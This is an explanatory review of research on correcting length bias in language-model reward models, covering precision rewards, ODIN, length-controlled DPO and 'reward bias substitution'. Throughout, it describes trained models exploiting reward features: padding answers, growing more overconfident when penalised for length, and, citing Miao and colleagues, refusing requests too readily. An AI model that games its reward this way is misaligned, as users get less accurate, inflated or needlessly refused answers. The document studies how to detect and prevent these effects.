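*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another weakness of such weighted sums. An answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the loss by meeting easier ones.

Ryu and colleagues also added two general criteria to every rubric, that every part of the answer should be necessary and that every claim should be correct. The answers were still 3.5 times as long as the base model's. Under a yes-or-no criterion, an answer gets the same score whether it has one unnecessary sentence or thirty, so removing one of the thirty doesn't raise the reward, whereas the precision score rises with each one removed.

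The precision reward also improved compliance with the absence-based criteria, even though it gave them no extra weight. The base model met 40.4% of these criteria, the model trained with the standard reward met 37.2%, and the model trained with the precision reward (β = 1.25) met 42.9%.

### Who decides what was needed

This method counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet the rubric. If someone asks about the dose of a painkiller and the rubric's writer forgot about alcohol, a warning about alcohol lowers precision just as an irrelevant sentence would. The image recipe avoids some of these mistakes by not penalising additions to neutral and open requests. The precision reward has no such exemption, though the judge can set a lower minimum for questions that call for a list or several steps.

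The method can also leave in content that a reader might not want. One person asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether any medicine treats such coughs. The model trained with the standard reward wrote an answer, signed it "Stay well! Qwen", and then restarted several times, adding more detail, until it ran out of space. The precision-trained model answered only once, but it still described five kinds of medicine, including expectorants, which it said do not treat the underlying allergy.

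The preference figures also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The main comparison used the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, which penalise long answers quite strongly. Ryu and colleagues repeated it with different instructions for some of their models. In one variant of the precision reward, a language model wrote precision criteria for each question before training. The model trained with this variant gave answers 2.8 times as long as the base model's. GPT-5.4 preferred these answers 20.7% of the time under the first instructions and 88.6% under the second.

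The precision reward did well in both tests, with preference rates of 68.0% and 84.8% at β = 1. The researchers left the standard rubric reward out of the second test because it had done so badly in the first, but its answers might also have done much better with a judge less concerned about length. No people compared the answers, so it is unclear how much of the padding patients would have minded.

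## Does correcting one habit push the model into another?

A reward that shortens answers may leave users worse off. Suppose a chatbot writes long answers with many caveats, and its developer trains it to be brief. The model may save words by dropping the caveats, which makes its answers sound more certain than they should. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a developer stops a score from rewarding one feature, optimisation then exploits other features that the score still favours.

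Correcting one habit can push a model into another because features of an answer tend to vary together. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than replies that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. A penalty on length might therefore favour replies that wrongly take the writer's side.

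### The case for correcting length

Researchers have corrected rewards for length since at least 2023. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model and found that longer answers tended to score much higher. The researchers then trained a small second model to absorb the effect of length, and discarded it before reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting policy's shorter answers to those of a policy trained with the ordinary reward model about 57% of the time.

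*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) splits the score into a quality part and a length part. The sum of the two is trained to predict people's votes, and an extra training term pushes the length part to correlate with length and the quality part not to. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality part. The researchers trained many policies with different settings and compared those whose answers were about equally long. Policies trained on the quality part scored higher than those trained on an ordinary reward, whether or not that reward included a fixed penalty per token.

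Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, adapted the idea to DPO, which has no separate reward model to correct. In their two datasets, preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones (80 tokens against 76 in one, 38 against 35 in the other), but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long. They changed the predicted chance that the preferred answer *w* beats the rejected answer *l* to

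$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\,r_w - r_l + \alpha(\ell_w - \ell_l)\,]}}$$

Here *r* is the score that DPO derives from the policy's probabilities, ℓ is an answer's length in tokens, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the preferred answer is longer, its length accounts for part of the preference, so training raises its probability by less.

This change let Park and colleagues use a smaller β, which allows stronger optimisation, without making answers longer than ordinary DPO did at a larger β. At equal average length, the win rate improved by nearly 20% on dialogue and nearly 15% on summaries. The judge was GPT-4, whose tendency to favour long answers can't easily explain a gain for a method that restrains length.

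These results are the best argument for correcting length. A developer whose users complain mainly about padding might also accept a small increase in another habit, but needs to know about it.

### How far a score relies on a feature

Lamparth and colleagues start with a list of measurable features, such as length and confidence, and a fixed set of test answers. They find the weights *g* that best predict the score from the features:

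$$r \approx g_1\phi_1 + g_2\phi_2 + \dots, \qquad g = \left(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}[\Phi\,r]$$

Here φ₁ is the amount of the first feature in an answer, Φ is the column of all the features, and the averages are over the test answers. The weight *g*₁ is the score's reliance on the first feature. If that feature is length, the simplest correction subtracts its contribution:

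$$r_{\text{new}} = r - g_1\phi_1$$

On the test answers, the new score's reliance on length is exactly zero and its reliance on every other listed feature is unchanged, so the correction appears to have had only its intended effect.

A small example shows how optimisation can still produce a side effect. Measure length and confidence in standard deviations from the base model's average, and suppose both follow a bell curve. Long answers contain more hedging, so the two have a correlation ρ of −0.5. The score gives 1 point per standard deviation of each. For features like these, the exponential reweighting formula changes the averages by

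$$\text{length: } \frac{g_1 + \rho\,g_2}{\beta}, \qquad \text{confidence: } \frac{g_2 + \rho\,g_1}{\beta}$$

With β = 1, the results are:

| | Reliance on length, test data | Reliance on confidence, test data | Change in policy's length | Change in policy's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Corrected score | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

Removing the credit for length from the score doubles the rise in confidence, even though the corrected score gives confidence no extra credit. The credit for length had partly offset the credit for confidence by favouring long, hedged answers.

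The answers may also get worse. Suppose accuracy has a correlation of 0.2 with length and none with confidence, and the score doesn't directly reward accuracy. The original score makes the policy 0.2 standard deviations more accurate than the base model, because longer answers are slightly more accurate. Under the corrected score, the policy loses that gain.

Correcting one habit can also weaken the push towards another. If length and confidence had a correlation of +0.5, the original score would raise confidence by 1.5 and the corrected score by only 1.

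### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two optimised policies, one trained with the original score and one with the corrected score. They consider whether the true quality of the answers changed, and whether any listed unwanted feature other than the one the developer targeted changed.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changed | Another unwanted feature changed |
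|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection has two possible causes. The developer may have made the correction too strong, in which case a weaker one would help. Or the feature may have carried useful information, so that even a weak correction does harm. Answers may be longer, for example, because they explain more. Developers can tell the two causes apart by trying several correction strengths.

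The names in the right-hand column are misleading because they apply whether the other feature rose or fell. For example, a length correction that also reduced flattery would count as a "contaminated success", although most developers would welcome it.

### Why scores on fixed answers can't settle the matter

The central theorem is that no score computed from a fixed test set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the test set includes the true quality of every answer.

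The proof uses four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test answers, and differ only in the base model. The reward model gives 1 point each for length, confidence and accuracy, and the correction removes the credit for length. True quality is accuracy alone. The table shows the four cases with β = 1.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with accuracy | Effect of correction on confidence | Effect of correction on accuracy | Outcome |
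|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test answers and their scores are identical in all four cases, so any calculation based only on them gives the same result. The outcomes differ because they depend on how features vary together in the base model's answers, which the test set doesn't contain.

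The theorem therefore matters most for benchmarks whose answers come from other models, as they usually do in reward-model benchmarks. A developer who knows β and tests on the base model's own answers can use the reweighting formula to estimate the outcome from them. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception but warn that the estimate is unreliable if the optimised policy produces answers that the base model rarely would.

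Despite the theorem, a benchmark can help a developer choose between reward models, though it can't certify a particular correction. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models of varying quality and optimised policies against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the policies did under best-of-*n* sampling, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning.

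A matching positive theorem states that measurements on the optimised policies' own answers are enough to identify the outcome. The proof is short because the table above defines each outcome by the changes in average quality and in the average level of each listed feature, which can be measured from those answers.

A developer needs a trustworthy measure of true quality, which the reward was supposed to supply, and a complete list of unwanted features. Both are hard to obtain. If the list covers length, confidence and flattery, but the model starts adding emojis, the method will miss the emojis. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a good result rules out substitution only among the features measured. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, with at least two base models, under best-of-*n* sampling or a short training run.

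### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on general chat requests. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored each answer, and the researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in it. They trained four copies at each penalty strength for 600 steps, using different random seeds.

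They then tested the models on 1,000 open trivia questions, asking for an answer and the probability that it was correct, and on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They measured answer length on separate chat requests.

| | Base model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
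| Accuracy on trivia | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the stronger penalty, answers became shorter, accuracy on trivia fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by 4 points. Confidence also became a poorer guide to accuracy, as the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65% (50% would be random). A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

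In the runs without a penalty, trivia accuracy and confidence stayed almost the same as in the base model. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the damage, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it.

The evidence that confidence replaced length is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from a fall in accuracy. The researchers also measured confidence on trivia questions that asked for a probability, while the reward model had scored ordinary chat answers. They didn't test whether the reward model favoured confident wording in the trained models' answers, or whether the penalty made models refuse more questions. Counting phrases such as "I'm not sure" in the chat answers would have been a more direct test.

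The experiment is also better evidence about strong penalties than about removing a bias, because training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 6%, leaving little growth to correct. The penalty of 4 brought length back to slightly below the base model's, with no statistically clear change in confidence or trivia accuracy. The clear damage came with the penalty of 8, which made answers 11% shorter than the base model's. Lamparth and colleagues suspect that four runs were too few to detect harm from the weaker penalty. This is possible, since its 95% interval for trivia accuracy runs from 47% to 57%. The interval for the stronger penalty is 29% to 52%, which suggests that the damage varied a lot between runs.

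The Reddit replies had suggested that a length penalty might increase agreement with users, but this didn't clearly happen. When a user challenged them, the models abandoned 58% of their correct answers without a penalty, and 65% and 60% with the two penalties. Neither increase was statistically clear. A correlation between two features therefore doesn't reliably predict what a correction will do.

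### Published corrections under best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections with best-of-*n* sampling. One, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of score against length across answers to many requests, then subtracts the curve from the scores. The other, by Fein and colleagues, edits the reward model's internal representation to remove a direction that stands for padding.

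In a best-of-*n* test, a small language model wrote 64 answers to each request and a reward model chose one. With all requests pooled, Huang and colleagues' correction cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the reward model chooses only among answers to the same request, and within requests the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

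The table gives the within-request correlations for five reward models. The length-adjusted win rates show how often a judge preferred the corrected model's choice to the original model's.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After curve | Win rate, curve | After removing direction | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
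| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

The curve turned a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones in all three Skywork models. Removing the direction brought every correlation closer to zero and improved the choices of four reward models, but it did the most harm to the fifth.

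Even the within-request correlation poorly predicted whether a model's choices would improve. Correction with the curve left Skywork Qwen 0.6B with the strongest preference for short answers in the table, yet its choices improved slightly. The other correction left the Allen Institute model with almost no length preference, but its choices got worse.

These tests support the warning about relying on a summary of fixed data. They provide no direct evidence of substitution, because the researchers measured only one unwanted feature, length. Most of the win rates are also within two points of 50%. Huang and colleagues' own results were more favourable, with DPO using their corrected rewards raising length-adjusted win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points.

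### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and concluded that none reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the best-of-*n* tests above. Twelve reported better results after optimisation but didn't measure enough other features. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

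The method of Park and colleagues is among the five. On summaries, with β at 0.05, its win rate against the dataset's preferred answers fell from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues called the decreases on that task statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this one was significant. Both this fall and the earlier gain of nearly 15% can be real, because the gain is between runs with different values of β and similar lengths, while the fall is between runs with the same β and different lengths. GPT-4's bias toward long answers could account for some of the fall.

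*ODIN* is among the 12 works with better results, but later tests by other groups were less favourable. In one, a judge preferred *ODIN*'s policy in 28% of comparisons and the uncorrected policy in 31%, with the rest tied. Both policies had trained for the same number of steps, and *ODIN*'s answers were about a fifth shorter. In another test, *ODIN*'s policy had a win rate of 12%, compared with 19% for the uncorrected policy. But *ODIN*'s policy also did worse than the model before reinforcement learning, so that training run may have failed.

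The survey shows that researchers have seldom looked for side effects, but does not show that they occur. Its standard is also demanding, and even the best-of-*n* tests by Lamparth and colleagues don't meet it. The published results for the image veto on garbled lettering don't meet it either, but the models with and without the veto failed on largely different requests, which is a reason to check what else the veto changed.

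### How far one small model supports a general claim

The 3-billion-parameter experiment shows that a length penalty can do hidden damage. It used one base model, one reward model and one set of training requests, so it can't show how often this happens. A larger model might shorten its answers by cutting repetition and keep its caveats, or it might be better at finding other features that the reward model scores highly.

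Some evidence from other settings also suggests that correcting one habit can push a model into another. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues, who applied a similar length penalty to three larger language models with a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the models became too ready to refuse requests. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but didn't compare how often models refused with and without the penalty. In image recognition, Li and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one misleading cue made it rely more on another.

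Other evidence suggests that habits can shrink together. When Beigi and colleagues trained a policy to exploit a reward model's bias toward either flattery or wordiness, the other habit increased too. Correcting one might therefore reduce both. This fits the worked example, where the sign of the correlation determines whether confidence rises or falls.

The evidence so far gives more reason to check for side effects than to expect them. In a stronger test, researchers would train several base models against several reward models, with a penalty just large enough to keep answers at their original length. They would count caveats, flattery, formatting and refusals in ordinary answers before and after training, and ask the people who made the requests which answers they preferred.
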